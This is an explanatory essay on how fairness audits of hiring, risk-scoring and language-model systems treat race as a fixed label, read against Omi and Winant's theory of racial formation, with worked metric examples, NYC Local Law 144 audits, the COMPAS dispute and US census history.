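# Fixed racial categories in fairness audits and Omi and Winant's theory of racial formation

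## How a fairness audit uses race, and what it holds fixed

A fairness audit tests whether a system's decisions, errors or outputs differ between social groups. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, or a language model. Companies, regulators and academic researchers carry out these audits, and race is among the groupings they examine most.

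An auditor needs a list of races before comparing racial groups. The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant argue that no such list is natural or permanent, because political struggle keeps making and remaking racial categories. They call this process racial formation. If they are right, the groups in an audit may change while the audit's list stays the same. How much that matters depends on where the audit uses race and what the auditor treats as fixed.

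A fairness auditor starts with a set of decisions, such as which applicants a program passed on to a recruiter. Some audits also need outcomes, for example whether a borrower later repaid a loan or police arrested a defendant again. Each person needs a group label, which is the racial category given for them in the audit's data. The auditor then sorts the decisions by group and calculates a fairness metric, a number that compares the groups.

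### Four ways of comparing groups

Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, which can give conflicting results for the same system. In a hypothetical case, a program screens 200 job applicants, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable for the job | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 12 | 10 |
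| Selected in total | 60 | 42 |

Three of the standard definitions appear in Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, a paper that brings the sociology of race to bear on this kind of measurement. Demographic parity requires equal rates of selection:

P(selected | Group A) = P(selected | Group B)

The program selects 60% of Group A and 42% of Group B, so it fails by 18 percentage points.

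Equal opportunity looks only at people whose true outcome was good, here the suitable applicants:

P(selected | suitable, Group A) = P(selected | suitable, Group B)

The program selects 48 of 60 suitable applicants in Group A and 32 of 40 in Group B. Both rates are 80%, so it passes the test of equal selection rates among suitable applicants. A stricter test, equalized odds, also requires equal selection rates among unsuitable applicants. The program fails this test because it selects 30% of unsuitable applicants in Group A (12 of 40) and 17% in Group B (10 of 60).

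Calibration turns the question round. It requires that a given score carry the same information whoever receives it:

P(suitable | score, Group A) = P(suitable | score, Group B), for every score

This program has only two scores, "select" and "reject". Of the 40 people it rejects in Group A, 12 were suitable, or 30%. Of the 58 it rejects in Group B, 8 were suitable, or 14%. A rejection therefore means something different in each group, and calibration fails. (In real hiring an employer seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed, which limits the use of any metric that needs outcomes.)

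The impact ratio needs no outcomes at all. It is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

For Group B this gives 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. US employment regulators have traditionally applied the four-fifths rule to this ratio, under which a value below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B would have needed 48 selections to reach 0.8. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace civil rights, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

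People who debate fairness metrics usually disagree about which of these formulas to prefer. But all of the formulas use the group labels A and B, and the calculation is the same no matter who assigned the labels or why.

### What an auditor settles in advance

The list of racial groups that an audit uses determines which disparities it can detect. Official US practice has long counted people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White, although many of them do not see themselves that way. Mickel (2024) observes in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that an auditor who follows this practice cannot find out whether a model performs badly for them. Shorter lists hide more disparities. According to Wang (2025) in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, dividing Americans into Black and White would have left out 11% of the population in 2023.

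Besides a list of racial categories, an audit needs an assignment rule, which determines the category a person or a text is placed in. The applicant may tick a box, a clerk may judge by eye, or an analyst may infer race from a name and address. Two auditors who use the same list but different rules can end up comparing different people. Mickel points out that "Black" includes Aboriginal people in Australia but would not in the United States, and that South Africa has a separate category for many people of mixed African ancestry whom Americans would count as Black. When a dataset built on one country's understanding of race is reused in another, the same word refers to a different population.

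Race labels are recorded at a particular time, and auditors usually assume they are still correct. Wang suggests that auditors may have to collect labels again as time and context change, depending on the kind of identity. But when Gerchick and colleagues compared hiring audits from 2023 with their 2024 successors, some of the new audits appeared to cover data from the same period as the old ones.

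An audit's result can also depend on the comparison group. Suppose a program selects 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84 against the White rate, which meets the four-fifths threshold. Against the Asian rate, the same decisions give a ratio of 0.70, which falls below it. Always comparing against the group with the highest selection rate should remove this choice, but auditors differ over which groups may count as that group, and this can change whether the program passes.

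Auditors seldom state their assumption that race is an attribute of a person, a value in a column like height or postcode. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) note that phrases such as "demographic attributes" and "sensitive features" mostly refer to variables in a dataset. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes object to this habit in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018). They argue that "Black" and "White" are ranked positions in a social hierarchy, which analysts turn into neutral names for kinds of individual. The formulas above do this too, since swapping the two labels leaves the gap in selection rates at 18 points, although a gap that adds to an old disadvantage may be a different wrong from one that counteracts it.

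Wang found a case where treating groups as interchangeable produced a nonsensical test. One well-known benchmark began with real stereotypes, including the claim that women should not work in science and engineering. To enlarge it, its developers applied every stereotype to every group on their list, so it also tested for the "stereotype" that Asians should not work in science and engineering.

Hanna and colleagues would still keep racial labels. They hold that race, though people created it, still governs how institutions treat people, and that breaking down results by race can be an important tool. But they ask auditors to know which aspect of race they have measured.

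### Which race the label measures

That request makes sense only if a person can have more than one race at the same time, which the sociologist Wendy Roth's scheme allows. Roth treats race as several variables that often match but sometimes differ. The table follows the version that Hanna and colleagues adapted for work on algorithms.

| Dimension | What it is | How researchers usually measure it | What it suits |
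|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How a person sees himself or herself, with no preset options | Open question | Voting, political mobilisation, social networks |
| Self-classification | The box a person ticks on a form | Closed question | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | What others take the person to be at first sight | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
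| Observed race, from interaction | What others conclude from an accent, a surname or a conversation | An interviewer's judgement after contact | Discrimination at work and in housing, or over language |
| Reflected race | The race a person believes others see | Question about what most people assume | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Interviewer's rating or a colour scale | Discrimination, segregation, disparities in criminal justice and health care |

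Discrimination depends on how others perceive a person's race, not on the person's identity or self-classification. Suppose a woman ticks "Two or More Races" on every form, but landlords who meet her take her to be Black. If they turn her away, they are acting on what they saw. An audit that classifies her by the box she ticked will count the refusal under the wrong group.

Employment audits are open to this mismatch. Hanna and colleagues class the self-identification forms that employers hand out as self-classification, but their table pairs workplace discrimination with race as others observe it in interaction. How much the mismatch distorts a result depends on how often the two measures differ, and for many people they coincide. However, in research that Hanna and colleagues review, the sociologists Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared five ways of measuring race as predictors of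 inequality in the United States. The results varied with the measure, and a five-category version of self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the others did. Self-identified race may therefore be a good measure of the accumulated disadvantage that a program picks up from its training data, even when it is a poor guide to one recruiter's prejudice.

Software complicates the scheme further, because a program that reads CVs has no contact with the applicants. Hanna and colleagues remark that in computer vision, observed race and phenotype more or less merge, because the system has only the image. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used phenotype in *Gender Shades* (2018), their audit of commercial face analysis, sorting faces by skin type because they considered racial labels unstable. Hanna and colleagues approve but warn against treating skin type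 as race itself.

### The sheriff's labels in the COMPAS dispute

In the best-known fairness audit, the race labels attracted little attention. COMPAS scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, and in 2016 journalists at the US news organisation ProPublica reported that it treated Black defendants worse than White ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, reanalysed the data and rejected the finding. The two disagreed largely about metrics. ProPublica compared error rates, which is close to equality of odds, while Northpointe looked at whether a score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, which is close to calibration.

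Both sides used the same racial labels, as did the outside researchers who joined in later. ProPublica had obtained the labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida through a public records request. The office sorted defendants into Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. These categories nearly match those in the US census, but the office had no category for Pacific Islanders and counted "Hispanic" as a race, while the census counts it as an ethnicity.

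In 2019, Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, how the office decided which racial category each person belonged in, and he replied that he did not know. Some police forces ask the person, some copy an existing state record, and some have an officer judge by appearance. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told the researchers that a person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

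Uncertainty about who assigned the racial labels does not make ProPublica's disparity unreal. If deputies judged by appearance, the labels recorded observed race, which Roth's scheme recommends for studying criminal justice, and they may have suited the purpose better than self-reported race would have. If defendants classified themselves, the labels suited it less well. Years of reanalysis did not settle whether deputies or defendants chose the labels, because the reanalyses took the race column as given.

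### New York City's borrowed list

New York City has written the category list into law for hiring. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit must report the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

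The city did not draw up a list of races. Its rule defines a category as "any component 1 category required to be reported by employers" under US law, and takes those categories from a form called the EEO-1. Employers use this form to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government, and there is now a proposal to end it. The City of New York illustrates the calculation with an invented vendor whose data yield seven groups:

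| Category on the form | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 0.97 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 0.84 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 0.85 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 0.95 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 0.85 |
| Two or More Races | 213 | 96 | 0.87 |

Every category after the first has the note "Not Hispanic or Latino", so a person who is both Black and Hispanic appears only as Hispanic. The rule also lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could lawfully omit the 41 Native American applicants, who are 1.6% of this table. When the city's example splits the groups by sex, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. The tool selected seven of these 17 women, and one more selection would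 have raised the ratio to 0.90.

People without a usable label drop out of the calculation, and the auditor reports only how many there were, which is 250 in the city's example. Gerchick and colleagues devised a way to calculate how much these missing labels could affect the results. If a group has *n* applicants with known race, *s* of them selected, and *x* people in the data have no label, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). If all 250 people in the city's example lacked a racial label, the rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170/640 or as high as 420/640, and the impact ratio, which the table gives as 0.84, could fall anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. The extremes assume that every unlabelled person belongs to one group, which the researchers concede is unlikely.

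Gerchick and colleagues studied all 116 audits under the law that they could find up to November 2024, from 44 published reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no race or sex on record, and several audits lacked this information for more than half of applicants. At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of audits. When the researchers applied their bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, or 28% if applicants with missing data resembled the rest. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

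The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties from employers who skip the audit, its publication or the notices to candidates, of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. For two years the department seems to have done little to enforce the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In June 2025 Mayuga (2025), then the department's commissioner, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received few complaints and took "an education-first approach".

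The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in 32 cases where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, and that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out fairness audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

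The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed it, but the agency that enforces it has changed. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget and staff, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that his AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The alert is a lawyers' forecast of where the agency may look next, which is weaker evidence of stricter enforcement than a fine would be. Stricter enforcement would lead more employers to publish audits, but all of those audits would still use the federal form's categories.

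### How researchers choose their categories

Academic auditors have no such form to follow, and their racial categories vary. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) reviewed 60 papers on race and fairness from FAccT, the field's leading conference, between 2018 and 2020. Twenty-four never put race into formal categories, and 12 left the categories abstract for later users to fill in. The other 24 named specific groups, using 14 different lists. Eleven papers divided people into Black and White or close equivalents. Eight used more than two races and produced nine lists, because some had several. No paper used the exact list from the US census.

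Papers disclosed their rules for assigning people to racial categories less often than they listed the categories. Only 3 of the 24 papers (12.5%) disclosed how they handled multiracial people, so readers of the other 21 cannot tell who is in the groups. Of the three, one labeled multiracial people "mixed", another put them under "other", and the third removed them from the analysis.

Abdu and colleagues acknowledge that these counts have limits. One author did the coding, the sample comes from a single conference in its first three years, and they make no claim that the results generalise. Later work is consistent with their findings but does not repeat the count. Mickel argued in 2024 that researchers still seldom justify their categories and explain even less often how people come to be in them, and offered a documentation form as a remedy. In 2025, Wang described the Black and White division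 as the usual one. The newest survey, *Whose Safety?* (2026), is narrower. It found 77 papers at ten AI venues that name Black communities in their titles or abstracts. That figure is a minimum, because the method misses papers that discuss race only in the main text or imply it with a phrase like "dark-skinned patients". It also does not show how the researchers drew their categories.

Variety need not be a fault, since, as Abdu and colleagues note, different settings may call for different groups. But readers can rarely judge whether the setting guided the choice. Only 13 of the 60 papers (21.7%) gave any reason for their categories. Among the 24 with specific groups, 9 did (37.5%). Some of the reasons concern the setting, but others concern convenience: the data already came in those categories, the algorithm could handle only two groups, or the smaller groups had too few members for reliable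 statistics. One team kept the Los Angeles City Attorney's categories because the office had organised its records that way. Another had no data on race or any other sensitive trait, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset instead.

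## What Omi and Winant mean by unstable and contested

Omi and Winant argue in *Racial Formation in the United States* that no one can settle for good what race is. An auditor who uses whatever racial categories the data came in assumes that someone else already has. The book came out in 1986, with a second edition in 1994 and a third in 2014, for which they rewrote every chapter. Sociologists have used it heavily. O'Brien, in *The Cambridge Handbook of Sociology*, reports a 2013 estimate that about 6% of all sociology articles on race since 1986 had cited it. Critics of fairness research have since used it too.

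Omi and Winant disagreed with colleagues who explained race in terms of something else. Some treated racial groups as ethnic groups that would assimilate once the law forbade discrimination. Others considered race a by-product of class because employers used it to divide and exploit workers. A third group traced racial exploitation to colonial powers that had broken a people's ties with its wider diaspora. Omi and Winant thought all of them neglected race itself, which they called an "organizing principle of social relations".

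### Neither an essence nor an illusion

In 1986, Omi and Winant described race as an "unstable and 'decentered' complex of social meanings" that political struggle keeps transforming (quoted in O'Brien). "Decentered" means that no single factor, such as skin colour, ancestry or poverty, determines all the others. "Unstable" means that the meanings can change. "Contested", which Winant uses in a later summary, means that people fight over them.

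Omi and Winant warn against treating race as an essence, something fixed that a person has, like a blood group. They also warn against treating it as an illusion that hides a more basic division, such as class, and that society could get past by ceasing to notice it. In the 2014 edition they attack the "colour-blind" form of this second view, which advises people to see only individuals. They reply, in a passage quoted in Perlego's *What is Racial Formation Theory?* (2024), that race may have no biological basis but is "real as a social category with definite social consequences".

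In Omi and Winant's account, race differs from many other social divisions because people believe they can see it in skin colour, hair or the shape of a face. They call these differences "ocular" in the 2014 edition. But people in different times and places do not see or understand the same features in the same way, so bodily features inform racial judgements without determining them. Omi and Winant use "racialization" to mean giving a racial meaning to a group, practice or relationship that had none before, a definition they kept from 1986 to 2014.

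### Racial formation and racial projects

Their main definition did change between the 1994 and 2014 editions. In 1994 racial formation was the process by which racial categories are "created, inhabited, transformed, and destroyed". The legal scholars Carbado and Harris count this definition among the book's central contributions. According to the online reference work Global Social Theory, the 2014 definition refers instead to racial "identities", which people "lived out". The new wording moves the emphasis from the categories on a form towards the people who choose them, although the 2014 edition still criticises those categories at length.

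Racial formation happens through racial projects. The 1994 edition defines a project as both an interpretation or explanation of "racial dynamics" and an effort to "redistribute resources along particular racial lines". Under this definition, an idea about race that affects nobody's job, home or freedom is not yet a project, and neither is a policy with no racial interpretation. The encyclopedia entry *Formation, Racial* describes projects as the link between ideology and social structure. The looser 2014 definition covers efforts to shape how people and institutions acquire racial meaning and how that meaning becomes part of institutions. It no longer mentions resources, though readers of the new edition still treat their distribution as half of the idea.

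The largest example is the creation of "black" and "white" in North America. According to Omi and Winant, neither category existed there before the late seventeenth century. Africans who spoke different languages and thought of themselves as Ibo or Yoruba became "black", immigrants from various parts of Europe became "white", and the division helped to justify slavery. In a later project, opponents of affirmative action in the 1980s left the existing categories in place but wanted to change what Black people could claim from employers and universities. They complained of "reverse discrimination" and presented Black Americans as people who wanted an unfair advantage over fair-minded Whites.

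Racial projects can also be small. Perlego's examples include noticing a stranger's race, joining a Black Lives Matter march and stopping a driver because of race. Several projects compete at any time, and the 1994 edition describes five in American politics, from the far right to the radical democratic. A project may become hegemonic, a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci for rule that rests on consent as well as force. Under the 1994 definition, a government form that sorts people by race to enforce civil rights law is also a racial project, because it expresses an interpretation of race and affects how resources are distributed.

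### The state and the movements that oppose it

Omi and Winant argue that government plays the largest part in making race. They call it the racial state because they think legislatures, courts and agencies have defined race throughout American history in ways that distribute resources unequally. Many analysts had instead treated government as a neutral body that bigots sometimes corrupt.

Racial change comes from the interaction between the racial state and what the 1986 edition calls "racially based social movements". When a movement challenges the existing order, officials respond by admitting some of the people they had excluded. This protects the state from the charge of racism and leaves it in control of what race means. Omi and Winant call the result an "unstable equilibrium". The order lasts because officials keep adjusting it. The 2014 edition adds that periods of rising mobilisation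 are followed by periods of decline.

Both sides shaped the category "Asian American". Omi writes in *Racial Identity and the State* (1997) that nobody identified as Asian American before the late 1960s. Immigrants and their children identified as Chinese, Japanese, Filipino or Korean, and some of these groups had long been hostile to each other. But American laws and employers had treated them alike, barring them from immigration and citizenship and segregating them at work. After the civil rights movement, activists adopted a common label because of this shared treatment and made demands under it. Omi calls the result panethnicity, the joining of several national or ethnic groups into one. Officials had reason to accept the category because, as Omi explains in *The Changing Meaning of Race*, a later book chapter, a government can deal with a few large blocs more easily than with many small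 groups.

Outsiders also enforced the category. In 1982, two men who blamed Japanese carmakers for job losses in Detroit's car industry killed Vincent Chin, who was Chinese American. O'Brien notes that the killing drew Asian American groups closer together. But a label that is useful for political organizing may be a poor statistical category. Omi compares two Asian American groups using figures from a 1988 Census Bureau report. Japanese Americans had a poverty rate of 4.2% and a median family income 37% above the national average, while Laotian Americans had a poverty rate of 67.2% and a median income about a quarter of the average.

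### Susie Phipps's birth certificate

Omi wrote his 1997 article while the federal government was reviewing its racial categories. He opens with the case of Susie Guillory Phipps, which he and Winant had already used in their book. In 1977 Phipps, a 43-year-old woman in Louisiana, needed her birth certificate for a passport. She had always believed she was White, but a clerk in New Orleans showed her that the midwife had recorded her as "colored".

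Phipps sued the state to change the record. The state's genealogists traced her descent to a great-great-great-great-grandmother named Margarita, a Black slave. When the midwife filled in the certificate, Louisiana law counted anyone with "any traceable amount" of Black ancestry as Black. A 1970 statute, which the state repealed in 1983, forbade officials to call anyone with one thirty-second or less Black ancestry "colored". Margarita alone would not have made Phipps "colored" under that statute, because one ancestor six generations back contributes only 1/64. But the state's investigator had also counted other ancestors and was ready to prove a total of 5/32.

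In *Racial Formation*, Omi and Winant (1994) report that her lawyer challenged the statute's one thirty-second threshold by calling a retired professor, who cited research that most White people in Louisiana had at least one-twentieth Black ancestry. On that evidence, the statute would have made most of the state's White population Black. An assistant attorney general answered that Louisiana needed some racial classification to meet federal record-keeping requirements and to run programmes against genetic disease.

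Phipps lost her appeal. The court called the basis of the repealed law "wholly irrational", but ruled that officials had no duty to alter the certificate unless she could show that "White" was correct. The judges said the evidence concerned race as "physical appearance, heredity, self-perception, community recognition, and cultural bias", and that a court could answer only the legal question. *White By Definition*, a study of classification in Creole Louisiana, records a 1982 newspaper headline about the same conflict, which contrasted "Look at Me, I'm White" with a statute based on genealogy.

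In an auditor's terms, the people in the case disputed the assignment rule, not the category list. Phipps was White by appearance and upbringing and Black by ancestry, and Louisiana classified her by ancestry. Omi concludes from this that official definitions can differ from people's own sense of who they are.

### What Omi found in the federal categories

The federal government set its own list in 1977, in Statistical Directive No. 15. Congress had passed civil rights laws in the previous decade, and agencies needed comparable racial data to enforce them. Omi looked at how the directive defined each group.

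| Category in the 1977 directive | Who belongs |
|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | People with origins in the original peoples of North America who keep up a tribal affiliation or have community recognition |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | People descended from the first inhabitants of East Asia, Southeast Asia, the Pacific Islands or the Indian subcontinent |
| Black | People with origins in "any of the black racial groups of Africa" |
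| Hispanic | People of Spanish culture or origin, of any race |
| White | People with origins in the original peoples of Europe, North Africa or the Middle East |

The definitions use different criteria. Only the definition of "Black" refers to race, and it is circular, because a reader must already know which African groups are black. "Hispanic" is defined by culture. American Indians are the only group that must show a current tie to a community. Omi also found that the list did not fit some people, such as the native peoples of Central and South America, and Brazilians, who are South American but not of Spanish culture.

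These inconsistencies spread beyond the federal government because state agencies, companies and researchers adopted the directive's categories. Omi says social scientists use them because the data come coded that way, and Abdu and colleagues later found the same reason among fairness researchers. New York City's hiring law takes its list of categories from a federal form.

Omi's main concern is that agencies need stable categories, but the ways people identify themselves do not always fit those categories and can change, a difficulty that better definitions would not remove. To learn whether a group's income, health or treatment is improving, agencies must compare the same category in different years. They therefore want categories that stay the same, do not overlap, cover everyone and can be measured reliably over time. In both 1980 and 1990, according to the Census Bureau, 40% of Hispanic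 respondents answered the race and ethnicity questions "wrong" because they did not tick a box for each. The number of American Indians rose from 552,000 in 1960 to 1,959,000 in 1990, a 255% increase that births alone could not have produced. Much of the increase came from people who began to identify as American Indian as attitudes changed and as the identity brought tangible benefits.

The wording of a form can have a similar effect. The census asks about ancestry with an open question and prints some examples beneath it. "English" was an example in 1980 but not in 1990, and the number of Americans who reported English ancestry fell by 34%. The Census Bureau added "Cajun" to the examples in 1990, and the number of people who reported Cajun ancestry grew by more than 6,000%.

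A person's recorded race can change even when the person does not. Robert Hahn, an epidemiologist at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, matched the birth and death certificates of infants. A doctor or funeral director enters the race on a death certificate, and may go by appearance. Hahn found that these entries often differed from the race recorded at birth. As a result, official infant mortality rates were too low for several groups. The true rate was 46.9% higher for American Indians and 78.7% higher for Filipinos. Death certificates account for almost all of the Filipino error. Because 44.5% of Filipino deaths were not recorded as Filipino, the official rate included only 55.5% of them, which alone would make the true rate about 1.80 times the official one (1 ÷ 0.555).

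### What Omi recommends

Omi criticises the categories but does not propose a better list. Some conservatives had cited the confusion over them as grounds for ending racial record-keeping. Omi rejects this, calling accurate classification and record-keeping "essential" for tracking discrimination and judging whether policies reduce inequality. He is also sceptical of the statisticians who wanted to take the categories out of politics and have researchers define them scientifically, since he thinks no definition of race will stay coherent over time.

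So Omi is asking for accurate records in categories that he considers impossible to define consistently. He does not resolve this tension, and writes in his last section that the real world is "messy with no clear answers". But he asks what officials want to know when they define racial categories, and why. He also quotes the sociologist David Decker, who wanted researchers to state what they mean by race whenever they use it. In Decker's example, an arrest rate broken down by race could be evidence about unfair policing, the effects of discrimination on people's lives, or supposed inborn tendencies, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. If records can be accurate in Omi's scheme, then, they can only be accurate for a stated purpose.

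### Unstable does not mean unreal, arbitrary or quick to change

Phipps could not pick her race, even though Louisiana's rule for assigning it was absurd. In Omi and Winant's account, organised political effort can change racial categories, but a single person who disagrees with one may be unable to change it. "Black" and "white" served slaveholders, and "Asian American" served activists who had a common grievance, so the categories are not random either.

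Change can also be slow. Omi and Winant invited a misunderstanding when they wrote in 1986 that struggle "constantly" transforms racial meanings. Meanings may shift from one election to the next, but categories often last much longer. Americans still use "Black" and "White" more than three centuries after colonists began using them. Even when people can choose a new category, few may do so. Omi's later chapter cites estimates that 75% to 90% of those who ticked "Black" on the census could have claimed a multiracial identity. When the Census Bureau tested a multiracial option in 1996, only 1% of the whole sample chose it.

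A racial hierarchy can also persist while racial identities become less rigid. In *Race and racism*, Winant (2006) observes that racial identities had become more flexible and that formal systems such as apartheid and legal segregation had ended. Yet he finds that racial stratification continued, and that the life chances of the groups at the bottom had not changed significantly in the United States, South Africa or Europe.

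### The dispute with Feagin and Elias

The sociologists Joe Feagin and Sean Elias think that Omi and Winant pay too little attention to this persistence. Their criticism and a reply appeared in a 2013 symposium in the journal *Ethnic and Racial Studies*. Feagin and Elias argue that White racism is not central to the theory. A reader who is told that race comes out of struggles between movements and the state may picture two sides of roughly equal strength. Feagin and Elias want to know which group wins "these (often fixed) contests over concrete resources most of the time". They also object to a remark in the 1994 edition that the racism of the country's founding "lingers like a hangover", which they think plays down how directly slavery and its aftermath still affect who owns what.

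In a later chapter, Elias and Feagin describe the American state as "a major perpetrator of white racial oppression" that acts progressively only when it has to. They also accuse Omi and Winant of treating it mainly as a place where racial conflicts are settled. The charge seems overstated, because the racial state Omi and Winant describe distributes resources unequally and makes concessions to keep control.

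The legal scholar Calmore (1997) made a milder version of this complaint earlier, in *Exploring Michael Omi's "Messy" Real World of Race*, a reply to Omi's article in the same journal. Calmore had built on Omi and Winant's theory in his own work, but found serious discussion of racism "conspicuously missing" from the article. He feared that talking about race without racism would support the belief that racism is only individual prejudice, and mostly a thing of the past. Omi partly addresses this concern in his later chapter, where he asks how race relates to racism and treats shifts in the meaning of race as signs that "racialized power" is taking a new form.

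According to Global Social Theory's summary, Omi and Winant replied to Feagin and Elias that racial formation theory can deal with relations among many racial groups, beyond Black and White, and with political challenges to racism. This is a fair defence of the theory's range, but it does not by itself explain why White Americans have come out ahead for so long. Nor does that lasting advantage explain why Asian Americans became a group in the 1960s and not in the 1920s. The two sides are largely explaining different things, which may be why, in O'Brien's judgement, none of the theory's critics call it incorrect. *Rethinking racism again?* (2026) faults both racial formation and systemic racism theory for "groupism", the habit of treating groups as ready-made actors. The charge is an awkward fit for racial formation theory, which is about how groups come to exist.

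If Feagin and Elias are right that the racial hierarchy changes little, comparing Black and White outcomes in an audit may remain informative for a very long time, even as other categories on its list go out of date.

### Four kinds of change

Omi and Winant use "transformed" for many different events, from a new box on a census form to a new stereotype, and these would affect an audit in different ways. An auditor starts with a list of categories, assigns people or texts to them, often using cues such as names, and then compares how a system treats each group. Political struggle can alter any of these, which suggests dividing the changes into four kinds, though Omi and Winant don't make this division themselves.

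| Kind | What happens | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Change of list | Officials or researchers add, drop, merge or split a category | The Census Bureau added "Asian Indian" in 1980 |
| Change of membership | People move between categories while the list stays the same | Many people began to identify as American Indian between 1960 and 1990 |
| Change of signal | People come to read a name, word or look as marking a different race, or none | "Hindu" was a racial label in the United States in the early twentieth century and is now the name of a religious group |
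| Change of meaning | The standing or treatment attached to a category changes | Chinese and Japanese Americans went from "unassimilable aliens" to a "model minority" in the 1940s and 1950s |

Omi's history of Asian Indians in the United States shows how one kind of change can lead to another. Early in the twentieth century Americans called these immigrants "Hindu", although most were Sikhs. In 1923 the Supreme Court considered whether Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, could become a citizen, a right that then depended on being White. The justices accepted that he was "Caucasian" but ruled that he was not "White", because the "average man" could see the difference between a Scandinavian and a "brown Hindu". After the Second World War the government let Asian Indians naturalise, which changed their standing. Their leaders sought recognition as a minority after the civil rights era,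 and the 1980 census gave them their own category. By the 1990s younger activists preferred "South Asian", a term that also includes people from Pakistan and Bangladesh.

Other cases are hard to classify. The anthropologist Karen Brodkin argues that Jewish Americans "became white" after the Second World War, when the country adopted a broader idea of whiteness and many Jews entered the middle class. For neighbours who had not thought of Jews as White, this changed who belonged to the category. On a form that had always counted them as White, their category stayed the same, and only how other people treated them changed.

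## How official lists of races change

A change to the list of races is easier to date than a change in membership, signal or meaning, because it requires a new form. The US government has included race in every national census since 1790, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). "White" is the only category that has appeared in all of them.

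### Mixed-race categories and "Mexican"

The first U.S. census separated free White people from other free people and from slaves. In 1850 the census added a category, "mulatto", for people of mixed Black and White ancestry. Josiah Nott, a doctor in Alabama, believed that Black and White people were separate species and that their children together would be weak and short-lived. He wanted figures to prove it, and Senator Joseph Underwood of Kentucky took up the idea in Congress.

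Congress asked for finer divisions in 1890. Enumerators, the officials who went from house to house, had to record anyone with three-quarters or more "black blood" as black, three-eighths to five-eighths as mulatto, a quarter as quadroon, and an eighth or any trace as octoroon. They could not work out such fractions on a doorstep, and the Census Office admitted that the results had little value. It dropped the mixed categories in 1900, then brought "mulatto" back for 1910 and 1920. Mulattoes made up about 21% of the Black population in 1910 and 16% in 1920. Births and deaths cannot explain so fast a fall, so enumerators had presumably judged people differently. In 1930 the Census Bureau removed the category permanently and told enumerators to record a person with any Black ancestry as "Negro".

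The 1930 census also added "Mexican" to its list of races, while Congress was debating limits on immigration from Mexico. Enumerators filled in the forms, and they applied the label to people who were born in Mexico, or whose parents were, unless they were "definitely" White, Black, Indian, Chinese or Japanese. They counted about 1.4 million Mexicans. The Mexican government and Mexican American organisations objected, partly because US law reserved naturalisation for White people and people of African descent. In response, the Census Bureau went back in 1940 to counting Mexicans as White unless the enumerator took them to be Indian or of another race.

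### Self-identification and the 1977 standard

Americans began to choose their own race on the census in 1960, when the Census Bureau left forms for many households to complete themselves. By 1970 most households returned theirs by mail. The Bureau made this change mainly to save money and improve accuracy, but it also changed the basis for assigning race from an enumerator's impression to the person's own answer.

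Organised groups could now ask for a census category that their members would choose for themselves. Mexican American organisations won a question on Spanish origin in the 1970 census, though only a 5% sample of households received it. In 1976 Congress passed a resolution by Edward Roybal, a congressman from California, that required federal agencies to gather statistics on Americans of Spanish origin. The 1980 census included the question for everyone.

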